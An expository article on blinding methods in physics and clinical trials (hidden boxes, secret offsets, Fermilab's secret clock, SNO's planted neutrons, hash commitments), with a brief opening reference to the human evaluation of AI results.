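# Blind analysis in physics, blinded outcome assessment in trials, and the human evaluation of AI results

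## Why scientists hide results from themselves

In a blind analysis, researchers cannot see their result until they have fixed the choices that could change it. Particle physicists have used this method more and more since about 1990. Similarly, in many clinical trials, the patients, their doctors, or the people who judge how the patients fared do not know who received the treatment. Both fields use blinding because someone who knows which answer to expect tends to work towards it, usually without noticing. People who check the output of AI systems have the same tendency, for instance when a mathematician grades a machine's proof after hearing that it is correct.

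One of the earliest examples of blind analysis in physics dates from 1932, when Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, e/m. Earlier experiments had produced several widely differing values. Roodman explains in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that the ratio was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector in Dunnington's apparatus, so nobody could calculate e/m from the readings without knowing that angle. Dunnington asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees, but not exactly, and not to tell him the true figure. He finished the analysis, including the corrections, and measured the angle only when he was ready to publish. Each degree of difference from 340 changed the result by about 0.3%, and he could not know the size or direction of the change until he measured the angle.

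Dunnington settled his corrections and calculations before he could see what result they would give. In present-day terms, he froze his procedure and then unblinded the result by measuring the angle. He explained why in his paper: "It is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value."

Physicists still use the same trick. In April 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described a ten-year measurement of the gravitational constant by its physicist Stephan Schlamminger. He was repeating a 2007 French experiment and feared that he would unconsciously steer towards the French value, so a colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open it when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he left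 it shut. He opened it in July 2024, during a conference talk. After two more years of analysis the team published a value 0.0235% below the French one, which is a large gap for a fundamental constant. Nobody can say what an open analysis would have given, but Schlamminger caught the air-pressure problem before he could know whether correcting it would bring him nearer to the French result.

### How a known answer biases the work

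Klein and Roodman's 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describes three ways that knowing the answer can distort it.

Bias can enter, first, when physicists tune their selections. A particle physics experiment records far more events (collisions or decays) than it needs, and physicists keep those that pass a series of thresholds, called cuts. Often the quality of the measurement hardly changes across a wide range of thresholds, but the numerical result shifts slightly because each small change to a threshold adds or removes a few events. An analyst who can see the result at every setting may choose the one where it looks best, and can defend that setting as reasonable.

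For a single cut the damage is no larger than the statistical uncertainty. Over several cuts it compounds. Suppose that N events lie in the region where a signal would appear, and that none of them is a real signal. Cut number i would keep a fraction A of such events in the long run, but because the analyst tuned it on this very data set, it keeps a slightly larger fraction A′ here. After m cuts the apparent significance of the excess, S, is

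$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{A'_i}{A_i} - 1\right)\sqrt{N\prod_{i=1}^{m}A_i}$$

The square root is the typical random fluctuation in the number of background events that should survive, so S counts the surplus in standard deviations. Klein and Roodman take 2,500 events and ten cuts that each keep 90%, with an average bias of 1% per cut:

- Ten unbiased cuts keep 0.9¹⁰, or about 34.9%, which leaves 872 events. The typical fluctuation is √872, or about 29.5.
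- Ten biases of 1% multiply to 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105. The analyst therefore counts 963 events, a surplus of 91.
- Dividing 91 by 29.5 gives about 3.1 standard deviations.

Chance alone produces an upward excess of that size about once in a thousand attempts, so most readers would take it seriously. Klein and Roodman add that a bias of 1% per cut is not easy to reach. The first cut should keep 2,250 events, give or take 15, which is only 0.7%. To gain 1% at every cut, an analyst would have to tune hard, start from a lucky fluctuation, or work in a region where small changes in the threshold have unusually large effects.

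A simulation in Oser's lecture slides *Blind Analyses* (2010) gives a better idea of what ordinary tuning does. Oser imagines a graduate student with about 2,500 events in total and ten cuts, each of which can be placed anywhere between 0.88 and 0.92. For each cut, the student picks the value that makes the signal look strongest. Oser ran this procedure on 1,000 artificial data sets that contained only background. The average significance rose from zero to 1.1 standard deviations, and the chance of a result at three standard deviations rose from 0.2% to 4.5%. This effect is much milder than in the worked example, where the false signal is certain, but false alarms still increased twentyfold even though the student had good reason to consider every value in the range.

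The second route is the acceptance or rejection of single events. In a search for a very rare decay, two or three events may decide the outcome, and a physicist who looks closely at any event will nearly always find something odd about it. Throwing out the odd events makes the upper limit stricter than is justified, while keeping them can produce a discovery. Physicists can also discard whole blocks of data this way. Oser describes the A2 meson, a particle whose mass peak seemed in the 1960s to be split in two. The experimenters had discarded entire runs in which the split did not show. The detector was so complicated that they could always find some fault in a run, and in practice they looked for faults in the runs that disagreed. Robert Millikan wrote that his paper on the oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge included every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebook shows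 otherwise, according to Jeng in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. Some of the missing drops came from faulty runs or failed consistency checks. Millikan left out a few others only because the charge came out too far from the value he believed in. Jeng thinks that leaving out this last group appears to cross the line into fraud, but also that the reasons for discarding data form a continuum, with no obvious point at which good judgement stops.

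The third route is the decision to stop looking for mistakes, which Klein and Roodman think is probably the most common in their field. Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes how a physicist compares the result with theory or earlier experiments, searches for a bug if it disagrees, probably finds one, and carries on until the agreement is acceptable. Every bug found this way may be real, but the result is biased by the bugs that nobody looked for because the answer already seemed right. Jeng gives the example of Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light and found agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Later readers found several errors in their work, including logarithms taken to the wrong base, and correcting them raised the disagreement to 10%. If the same errors had pushed the result away from theory,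 Nichols and Hull would very likely have rechecked their arithmetic.

One laboratory's result can also lead the next to stop too early. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, its g-factor. They expected a value of 1 and reported 1.02 ± 0.10; the correct value is about 2. Around the same time the American physicist Barnett had obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard of Einstein's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Oser therefore doubts that a second, independent analysis can replace a blind one. If the first team is wrong, the second may stop once it gets the same number.

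### What the historical record supports

Anecdotes of this kind are easy to collect after the fact. It is harder to tell whether the bias has been common enough to affect the scientific record as a whole, and the evidence that it has is weaker than the anecdotes suggest.

The best-known series of measurements is that of the speed of light, whose uncertainty physicists reduced by a factor of 100,000 over about a century. Four measurements from 1930 to 1940 agree with one another but differ by 17 kilometres per second from the later, far more precise value. They used different techniques, which makes a shared fault in the apparatus a less plausible explanation. R. T. Birge, who reviewed these experiments in 1957, suspected that investigators looked for errors until their result came close to the accepted value, and then stopped. The longer series shows the same pattern in a graph by Henrion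 and Fischhoff, which Jeng reproduces. The values cluster for many years, then jump and cluster around a new value, often many error bars from the old one.

More recently, Klein and Roodman tried to quantify the effect. They compared measurements of four quantities from particle physics (the lifetimes of the neutron and of one type of kaon, the mass of the Λ particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay) with both the average that physicists accepted at the time and the value they accept now. For each comparison they used chi-squared, which is the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and the reference value, with each difference first divided by that measurement's stated uncertainty. If the reference value is right and the stated uncertainties are accurate, chi-squared should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements.

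| Reference point | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted at the time | 131.2 | 83 | 1.6 |
| Value accepted in 2004 | 249.7 | about 82 | 3.0 |

The old measurements are therefore closer to what the experimenters already believed than to the value accepted later. Both ratios are clearly above 1, so the measurements fit neither reference well, and the stated uncertainties were too small in any case. Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and warn that they selected the four quantities themselves. They also offer two explanations that involve no bias. Experiments of one period may have shared a technique with an unnoticed flaw, or physicists may not yet have known of a correction that would have moved every result towards the modern value. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) makes the same point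 about shared errors.

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, notes that the large shifts in the four histories coincide with large gains in accuracy. He takes this as a sign that the measuring technique changed radically, and concludes that experimenter bias "is not evident here". This is a reasonable reading of the jumps, but it does not rule out bias, because a new and much more precise technique would also lead physicists to abandon an old value they had been drifting towards. Chi-squared cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

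Other comparisons add a little evidence. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists consistently understated their errors, so results scattered more widely than the error bars allowed. Jeng points out the one exception, a ratio between two definitions of the ohm that was known in advance to equal exactly 1 if all calibrations are correct. Those results clustered so tightly around 1 that the probability of it happening by chance was 1 in 200. Roodman also found unusually close agreement in measurements of the ratio of B meson lifetimes, where chi-squared was 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. The probability of a value that low or lower is only 1.5%.

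Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, some of them from exercises in which many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results. In those exercises, 12% of pairs of results disagreed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. The difference could arise because knowing the right answer pulls results together. It could also arise because the exercises came largely from other fields, such as toxicology and analytical chemistry, whose laboratories may be worse at estimating their errors. *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances* (2026) cites earlier work by the same group on the distances to galaxies, in which later measurements clustered around the accepted values more closely than better methods alone would explain.

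The closest thing to a direct test is William Fairbank's search for free quarks, particles that should carry a third of the electron's charge. His group measured small niobium spheres and found charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly what quark theory predicted. Other groups found no such fractional charges. Fairbank's group then repeated the analysis with a random number added to the data, and when they removed it the charges were +0.189 and +0.253, which fit no major theory. Accounts differ on whether the repeat analysis used the original data. Jeng writes that it did, in which case the earlier agreement must have come from choices in the analysis. Oser writes that the group used new data, in which case the change could also have come from the new run.

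Bias of this kind has certainly happened, but nobody knows how often. Klein and Roodman's argument for preventing it does not depend on how common it is. Physicists can usually estimate an instrument's bias and include it in the stated uncertainty, but they have no way to estimate the size of a bias in their own judgement, so they can only prevent it. Golub answers that hiding data makes systematic errors harder to find and can conceal a surprise. He cites a story from Klein and Roodman themselves, in which a team searching for a rare pion decay concentrated on reducing backgrounds and missed a signal that it "could have seen on the first day". But the team was relying on an earlier experiment that had put the decay rate a hundred times too low, so expectation contributed to the miss as much as blinding did. Golub's concern is still fair, and its weight depends largely on how much a given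 method needs to hide.

### Four practices that share a vocabulary

Writers often use "blind" for several different things. A trial of a drug for knee pain can illustrate all of them.

*Blind analysis* hides the results from the people who process the data. For example, a trial's statistician might write and test all the code with the treatment labels scrambled, and see the true labels only once the code is final.

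*Blinding of patients and clinicians* concerns the people inside the experiment. If neither patient nor doctor knows who received the drug and who a dummy pill, hope cannot change what the patient reports and the doctor cannot give one group better care. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed able to add. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever nobody in the room knew the answer, because the horse was reading involuntary cues from the people watching. Electrons cannot read cues, but all three routes described above run through the analyst and do not need a subject that can respond. This counts against Golub's view, which takes the origin of blinding in research on human subjects as a sign that it has little place in physics.

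In *blinded outcome assessment*, the outcome assessor, who judges whether a patient improved, does not know which treatment the patient received. This is possible even in a trial of knee surgery, where the patient and the surgeon know the treatment but the examiner who scores the knee need not. Some trials have had the same patients assessed both with and without knowledge of their treatment, which makes it possible to measure how much that knowledge biases the assessment. The bias of physicists can seldom be measured this way.

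In *preregistration*, researchers publish their plan before the data come in, so that anyone can see later departures from it, but they hide nothing from themselves. Medical journal editors now require teams to register a trial before it starts. Klein and Roodman note that this is partly because some teams had repeated trials until they got a result they liked and published only that one. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog article on experimental psychology, finds that preregistration and blind analysis guard against the same faults, including hindsight bias and the search for significant results. Blind analysis needs at least two parties, one to disguise the data and one to analyse them, but it gives the analyst more flexibility. Researchers who write a plan before the data exist cannot foresee that a sensor will fail halfway through, whereas a blind analyst can find the failure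 in the disguised data and deal with it before the unblinding.

### Proving that a file has not changed

With each of these practices, outsiders have to trust that nobody altered the plan, or the secret number, after the result was out. A cryptographic commitment lets them check. It uses a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

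A team writes down its analysis plan, answer or judgement, computes the hash of the file, and publishes only the hash, in a place whose dates the team cannot alter. When the team later releases the file, anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches the published one, the file is the one that existed on the earlier date. Abbott's envelope served the same purpose for Schlamminger, but outsiders had to trust that nobody had swapped the paper inside. Abbott could have removed the need for that trust by publishing a hash of the number on the first day.

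He would have needed to add a long random string to the file before computing the hash, and to reveal the string along with the rest. Without it, if the secret is a six-digit number, an ordinary computer can hash all million possibilities within seconds and see which one matches. The same method would reveal a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

A hash also leaves two ways to cheat. A team could look at the result before writing the file, so someone else has to control access to the data. The team could also publish hashes of ten predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so a hash is worth little unless outsiders can see how many the team published and can insist that it reveal every prediction.

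## Hidden boxes and hidden offsets: E791, KTeV, BABAR and muon g-2

Golub's objection, that hiding data also hides mistakes and surprises, applies more to some blinding methods than others. A hidden box hides part of the data until the analysts have frozen their procedure, while a hidden offset leaves all the data visible and disguises only the final number. The choice depends mainly on whether physicists need to study the signal itself to measure it.

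### An empty box at Brookhaven

E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York around 1990, used the earliest hidden box that Roodman knows of. The team was looking for the decay of a long-lived neutral kaon into only an electron and a muon (a heavier relative of the electron). The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, in effect forbids this decay, so a few clear examples would have been a major discovery. The experiment could have detected it even if it happened about once in 100 billion kaon decays.

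The experimenters drew the box around the region where a real signal would appear. They used the energies and directions of the muon and the electron to calculate the mass of the particle that had produced them. In a real decay, this equals the kaon's mass. They also calculated the pair's sideways momentum relative to the kaon beam, which should be close to zero because no third particle carries any away. Most of the background came from a common decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino, in which the pion turned into a muon in flight. These events usually gave too low a mass because the neutrino escaped undetected.

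On a plot of mass against sideways momentum, genuine decays would therefore gather in one small area. The physicists hid the events in a box around this area and tuned their cuts on events with more than 12 MeV/c of sideways momentum, which lay outside it. When the cuts were final, they opened the box and found no events inside.

An empty box sets an upper limit on how often the decay can happen. If the true rate were high enough to produce 2.3 events on average, the chance of seeing none would be 10%, so zero events rule out any higher rate with 90% confidence. For E791, this means at most a few kaons in 100 billion decay this way. Readers can trust this limit more because nobody could have moved a cut to empty the box.

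A team usually hides a box somewhat larger than the region where it expects the signal. It can then shrink the signal region during the analysis, for example to improve the ratio of signal to background, but enlarging the region beyond the box would include data the team has already seen.

### When a box works, and what it can miss

Klein and Roodman set two conditions for this method. Physicists must know in advance where the signal would lie and what it would look like, and they must be able to estimate the background inside the box from events outside it. They need that estimate to interpret the number of events they find when they open the box. Suppose three strips of the plot leading up to a box, each as wide as the box, contain 80, 40 and 20 background events. The count halves from one strip to the next, so they can forecast about 10 in the box, and random fluctuations would typically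 change that number by about 3. Finding 11 events would give them no evidence of a signal, but 30 would need explaining.

Searches for rare decays of known particles usually meet both conditions. Searches for new particles often fail the first, because nobody knows the new particle's mass in advance. A hidden box also doesn't suit the measurement of a common decay, because physicists need to examine the signal events to learn how many the detector misses. None of the blind methods that Klein and Roodman describe works if people accept or reject events one at a time by eye.

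Even where both conditions seem to hold, the team may be wrong about the signal, as in the missed pion decay that Golub cites against blinding. The physicist Burton Richter, who told Klein and Roodman the story, was looking for pions that decay into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a neutrino. An earlier experiment had put the rate below about one pion in a million, but physicists at the European laboratory CERN saw the decay in about one in 10,000. When Richter heard this, he switched his search from delayed to prompt events and found the signal.

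Klein and Roodman call this a serious problem, but think a team can avoid it by exploring a small sample of its data without restriction. In Richter's case, a small sample would probably have been enough. A search designed to find a few events at a rate of one in a million would record hundreds if the rate were one in 10,000, and 5% of the data would still contain a clear signal. Some experiments have combined such a sample with a hidden box. Brookhaven's E888 opened 10% of the data inside its box, and MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, opened 0.5% of all its data.

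The sample has to be representative, so a team whose detector changes over time must draw it from the whole period. A larger sample reveals more surprises, but the analysts may tune their cuts to its random fluctuations, which then affect the result. If the sample exceeds about 30% of the data, Klein and Roodman recommend leaving it out of the final result.

### KTeV's secret constant

A hidden box would not have worked for KTeV, an experiment at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Its physicists had to study millions of signal decays in detail. They wanted to measure ε′/ε, a small number that describes one way in which nature treats matter and antimatter differently. It follows from four decay rates, each written Γ:

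$$\frac{\Gamma(K_L\to\pi^0\pi^0)\,/\,\Gamma(K_S\to\pi^0\pi^0)}{\Gamma(K_L\to\pi^+\pi^-)\,/\,\Gamma(K_S\to\pi^+\pi^-)} = 1 - 6\,\mathrm{Re}(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon)$$

Here K_L and K_S are the long-lived and short-lived neutral kaons, which decay into two neutral pions (top line) or two charged ones (bottom line). If there were no difference of this kind, the left-hand side would equal 1. "Re" stands for the real part of the number, which KTeV measured.

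An analyst could easily have steered this measurement without meaning to. KTeV was aiming for a precision of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Because the result comes from dividing by 6, an error of 0.001 in the left-hand side would shift it by 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about as much as the intended uncertainty. Yet the physicists had to use a simulation to correct the ratio of long-lived to short-lived kaons by roughly 10%, because the detector did not record both kinds equally well. They also had several values to steer towards, since two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5 standard deviations and theoretical estimates ranged from a few × 10⁻⁴ up to perhaps 15 × 10⁻⁴.

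They therefore altered the program that calculated ε′/ε so that it displayed

$$\varepsilon'/\varepsilon\ (\text{hidden}) = \pm 1 \times \varepsilon'/\varepsilon + C$$

A random number generator chose both the sign and the constant C, and the physicists knew neither. An invented example shows what this leaves visible. In units of 10⁻⁴, let the secret sign be minus and the secret constant 37. The analysts see only the right-hand column:

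| Calculation | True value | Displayed value |
|---|---|---|
| All data, original cut | 14 | 23 |
| All data, tighter cut | 16 | 21 |
| First half of the data, original cut | 13 | 24 |
| Second half of the data, original cut | 15 | 22 |

The analysts can see that the two halves of the data differ by 2 units and can check whether chance would explain the difference. They can also see that the tighter cut shifted the result by 2 units, and they can calculate the uncertainty, because neither the sign nor the constant affects it. But they cannot tell whether the true result is zero or which of the earlier experiments it supports. Because the sign is secret, they also cannot tell whether the tighter cut raised or lowered the true result. If the program had added only the constant, the display would have gone from 51 to 53, and anyone hoping for a large effect would have had a reason to prefer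 the tighter cut.

The constant C must come from a wide enough range. If it could only lie between −2 and 2, a displayed value of 16 would reveal the approximate result. KTeV drew it from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 × 10⁻⁴, several times the range of the theoretical estimates. The physicists had to remove the secret sign early because they could not fully evaluate their systematic errors without knowing the direction of each change. They kept the constant hidden until one week before they announced the result.

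### Two teams, two secrets

Large experiments often have several teams analyse the same data independently so that each can catch the others' errors. Oser objected to relying on this because a second team may stop looking for mistakes once its result matches the first team's. Hidden offsets make it much harder to stop on this basis. Each team starts with its own secret sign and constant, so it does not know the true result and cannot compare its result with the other team's.

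Suppose that team A sees 23, as above, and team B gets a true value of 16 from the same data. B's secret sign is plus and its secret constant is −52, so B sees −36. The teams cannot tell whether they agree. When both have finished, they switch to a common secret, for example a plus sign and a constant of −20. A now sees −6 and B sees −4, so they know that they differ by 2 units and can look for the cause without knowing either true value.

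At this stage the teams can still influence each other. They may stop looking for errors once their numbers match, and a mistake that both have made will remain. The common secret only prevents them from working towards a value from theory or another experiment.

### When a plot gives the answer away

Disguising a number doesn't help much if analysts can read the answer off a graph. The BABAR experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center had this problem when it measured sin2β, another quantity that describes a difference between matter and antimatter. Other measurements suggested a value of about 0.7, so the team started with a number in mind.

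BABAR produced B mesons in pairs. Physicists used the decay of one meson to identify the other as a B⁰ or its antiparticle, and recorded the time between the two decays, Δt, which is negative if the second meson decayed first. Leaving aside detector effects, the number of decays at each Δt follows

$$f_{\pm}(\Delta t) \propto e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau}\,\bigl[1 \pm \sin 2\beta\,\sin(\Delta m\,\Delta t)\bigr]$$

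The plus sign applies to one kind of meson and the minus sign to the other. τ is the B meson's lifetime, and Δm is the rate at which it turns into its antiparticle and back. If sin2β is zero, both curves are identical and symmetrical around Δt = 0. If sin2β is large, the curves lean in opposite directions, and anyone can see roughly how large it is. The analysts needed these plots to check that their model of the decay times fitted the data.

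They drew the plots with a disguised time:

$$\Delta t\ (\text{hidden}) = \pm 1 \times s_{\text{tag}} \times \Delta t + \text{offset}$$

The factor s_tag is 1 for one kind of meson and −1 for the other, so it reverses one of the two curves. Reversing Δt changes the sign of the sine in the formula above, so the reversed curve falls almost exactly on top of the other. The unknown offset hides the position of zero, so the analysts could not measure how far the combined curve leaned to one side. With perfect data they could still have seen that it was lopsided, but random scatter in the real sample hid this.

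The program that calculated sin2β used the true times and hid its result with a secret sign and constant, as KTeV's program had. The team also banned drawing the fitted curve over the data, because the curve would have shown the asymmetry that the scatter concealed. They judged the fit only by the differences between the data and the curve.

After doing the measurement twice, the team found that it did not need the disguise, because it could check the model with a single plot that added both kinds of meson together, which cancels the plus and minus terms. Roodman reports that BABAR physicists were wary of blind analysis at first, but it became their standard practice. A review committee or a wider group of colleagues usually had to be satisfied with an analysis before it was unblinded.

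### Giving the secret to an outsider

At KTeV the experimenters chose the seed, the starting number from which the generator produced the secret, but an outsider can hold the secret instead. In 1985 physicists at the University of California at Irvine were testing whether gravity weakens with the square of distance, and wanted to detect deviations as small as one part in 10,000. They knew the weight of one test mass, about 43 grams, only to within 1%. Somebody outside the group knew the exact figure and withheld it until the group was ready to report its first results. The group wanted to prevent what it called a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right. Klein and Roodman, who describe the case, doubted in 2005 that hiding one property of the apparatus could conceal the result of most modern particle experiments.

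Physicists at Fermilab later managed it when they measured the muon's magnetism. A muon acts as a tiny magnet, whose strength depends on a number called g. The simplest quantum theory gives exactly 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it slightly. Physicists study a = (g − 2)/2, which measures the excess, because undiscovered particles would also contribute to it. A clear difference between the measured value and the Standard Model's prediction would be evidence of something new.

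To find a, physicists store muons in a magnetic ring and measure two frequencies. One, ω_a, is the difference between how fast a muon's magnetic axis turns and how fast the muon circles the ring. The other, ω_p, is the frequency at which protons in water turn in the same magnetic field, and tells them how strong the field is. The excess is then

$$a = \frac{\omega_a}{\omega_p} \times (\text{constants known from other experiments})$$

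In an earlier version of the experiment, at Brookhaven, one team measured only ω_a and another only ω_p, and each added its own hidden offset. They could discuss their work freely because neither could calculate *a* from what the other told it. They combined the two frequencies only after both had finished. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (Abi, Albahri and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Brookhaven value was 3.7 standard deviations above the prediction theorists published in 2020. Fermilab repeated the experiment with the same ring magnet to find out whether the discrepancy was real.

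### Fermilab's wrong clock

Stored muons decay into positrons, and the number of high-energy positrons that reach the detectors rises and falls with frequency ω_a, about 229,000 times a second. Electronics record the arrival times by counting the ticks of a clock, which should run at 40 MHz (40 million ticks a second). Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set the clock to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz, 25 to 75 parts per million too slow, so the analysts did not know the exact length of a tick.

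If the clock runs at 39.998 MHz and an analyst assumes 40, every interval seems 50 parts per million shorter than it is, and the measured frequency is about 11.5 Hz too high. Brookhaven's result and the prediction differed by only 2.4 parts per million, or about half a hertz, so nobody could tell from the data whether Fermilab's result supported Brookhaven's or the prediction.

Only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the clock's real frequency, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022). In *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024), which covers the first three years of data, the collaboration thanks Greg Bock and Joe Lykken for setting the clock and monitoring its stability. A drifting clock would have ruined the measurement as well as the blinding. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab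 Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) adds that the clock sat in a covered, locked crate and that independent Fermilab scientists checked it weekly.

Each analysis team also had its own hidden offset. The team chose a phrase, and a program hashed it to seed a random number generator, which produced an offset of up to about 24 parts per million. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that the same phrase always gave the same offset, so the team could rerun its analysis without ever seeing the number. This protects only against unconscious bias, because a team member with the phrase and the program could presumably have worked out the offset. By contrast, no analyst could have worked out the clock's frequency from a computer file.

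The two layers let the teams compare results without learning the answer. They first worked with separate offsets, then switched to a common one and compared their results while the clock was still secret. *The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab* (2019) uses the term "relative unblinding" for this step. For the first result, published in 2021, they removed the common offset and revealed the clock's secret only after the final decision to publish, which required the whole collaboration to agree that the analysis was ready. By committing to publish a number they didn't yet know, they gave up the chance to keep looking for mistakes because they disliked the answer.

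A team at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator centre, uses software to keep its offset secret. The team studies muonium, an atom made of a muon and an electron, by exposing it to microwaves of different frequencies. One program draws a random offset of up to 8 kHz in either direction and encrypts it with a password. A second program decrypts the offset and adds it to every frequency the physicists enter, while the display on the microwave generator stays hidden. According to *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025), the offset has to be larger than the precision the team wants, but small enough to leave the strength of the microwaves almost unchanged.

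### What happened before the last unblinding

Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) reported the final Fermilab result, which used data from 2020 to 2023, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. Five groups produced seven main values of ω_a and 13 more as cross-checks. When they switched to the common offset and compared their results, they found small faults in how two of the seven main analyses handled the motion of the muon beam. Correcting them changed those values by a few parts per billion, compared with a final uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The collaboration then froze every part of the calculation and learned the clock's frequency.

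The groups had to decide how much disagreement to accept. Because they had all analysed nearly the same positrons, their results should have agreed much more closely than independent measurements would. In *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain that they made 200 artificial versions of each main dataset by drawing blocks of about ten minutes of data at random, with repeats allowed. The differences between two analyses across these versions showed how large a gap chance could produce, and the real gaps were within that range.

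They also found one block of data from the last year, labelled 6K, that did not fit well with the rest. An offset does not hide this sort of problem, because it shifts neighbouring blocks by the same amount. The physicists looked for changes in experimental conditions that could have affected the result. The next block was normal again. They kept 6K, although including it moved the 2020–2023 result by 24 parts per billion. The experimenters who split the A2 meson had discarded runs like this one whenever they could find a fault.

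While working on the new data, the collaboration found three problems in its published results. It had underestimated the effect of a small drop in the detectors' sensitivity, it now had a better model of a brief disturbance in the magnetic field, and one correction had the wrong sign. All three changes went in the same direction, and they shifted the second result, published in 2023, by 98 parts per billion, about half its stated uncertainty. Blinding guards only against the experimenters' own bias, and Klein and Roodman never claimed that it would prevent errors like these. But the collaboration settled the corrections before it unblinded the new data, so nobody could have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

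### The prediction moves

The table gives the measured values from the 2026 report by Aguillard and colleagues, with these corrections included, and the two predictions. All figures are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| Measurement or prediction of a | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab, data from 2018 | 116,592,050.6 | 53.9 |
| Fermilab, data from 2019 and 2020 | 116,592,070.1 | 25.3 |
| Fermilab, data from 2020 to 2023 | 116,592,071.0 | 16.2 |
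| All Fermilab data | 116,592,070.5 | 14.8 |
| World average, including Brookhaven | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |
| Standard Model prediction of 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Standard Model prediction of 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |

When Fermilab published its first result in 2021, the world average for muon g-2 was 4.2 standard deviations above the 2020 prediction. The more precise 2025 average is 5.8 standard deviations above that prediction. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* explains that particle physicists normally require a probability below 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to five standard deviations, before they claim a discovery. But a new prediction replaced the 2020 one in 2025, and the 2025 average is consistent with it, differing by only 0.6 standard deviations.

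The prediction shifted because theorists changed how they calculated one part of it, the contribution of short-lived particles made of quarks. In 2020 they had derived it from measurements of how often electrons and positrons annihilate into such particles. A newer measurement, from the CMD-3 experiment, then disagreed with the older ones. For the 2025 prediction, theorists left out all of these measurements and used lattice calculations, in which computers solve the equations of the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time.

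Blinding protected the measured value during these years. The three Fermilab results agree well with one another, and the teams obtained them without seeing whether an analysis choice moved their result closer to Brookhaven's, to the prediction or to their own earlier one. If the 2021 result had drifted towards the Standard Model prediction, it would have moved towards a number that theorists have since replaced.

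Blinding the Fermilab measurement could not show whether the prediction was right, and physicists still do not know why the two ways of calculating it disagree. The measurement is now about four times as precise as the prediction. Further lattice calculations and new electron–positron data, including some from the Belle II experiment in Japan, may resolve the disagreement. Physicists are also designing an experiment at CERN, MUonE, to measure the disputed contribution in a third way, by scattering muons off electrons.

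## Planted false signals: SNO, LIGO and dark-matter detectors

In experiments that count events, some teams add false events to the data, or remove real ones, without telling the analysts how many. The analysts can then inspect all the data they are given without knowing the true count. Hidden offsets and closed boxes are less suitable for these experiments. An offset doesn't disguise the count if analysts can count the events themselves, and a closed box hides the signal events along with the count.

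CDMSlite searched for lightweight particles of dark matter (the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity). During its second run, a new and unexpected source of background produced clusters of events in the region where a signal would lie. Loer (2019), in *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, notes that a closed box would have hidden these clusters until the team opened it. The team would then have had to decide which events to discard, having already seen the result.

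### Extra neutrons at SNO

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada measured how many neutrinos reach the Earth from the decay of boron-8 in the Sun. A neutrino that hits the detector's heavy water can split a deuterium nucleus and free a neutron, so the physicists counted neutrons. For the second phase they dissolved about two tons of sodium chloride in the water, because chlorine captures neutrons well and makes them easier to detect. They had already published a result from the first phase and did not want it to influence the second.

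The false events came from cosmic-ray muons, which can knock neutrons loose as they pass through the detector. These neutrons look almost identical to the ones that neutrinos free, so SNO normally discarded everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, the experimenters left a short gap in this exclusion period, close to the 5 milliseconds or so that a neutron takes to be captured. Some muon-induced neutrons therefore remained in the data, roughly as many as the physicists expected from neutrinos. The collaboration could not calculate how many because it did not know when the gap began or how long it lasted.

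SNO also removed between 20% and 40% of all events, again without revealing the exact fraction. An invented example shows why it helps to do both. Suppose the analysts count 1,000 events:

- If they know only that somebody has added events, the true number is at most 1,000.
- If they know only that somebody has removed 20 to 40%, the true number lies between 1,250 and 1,667.
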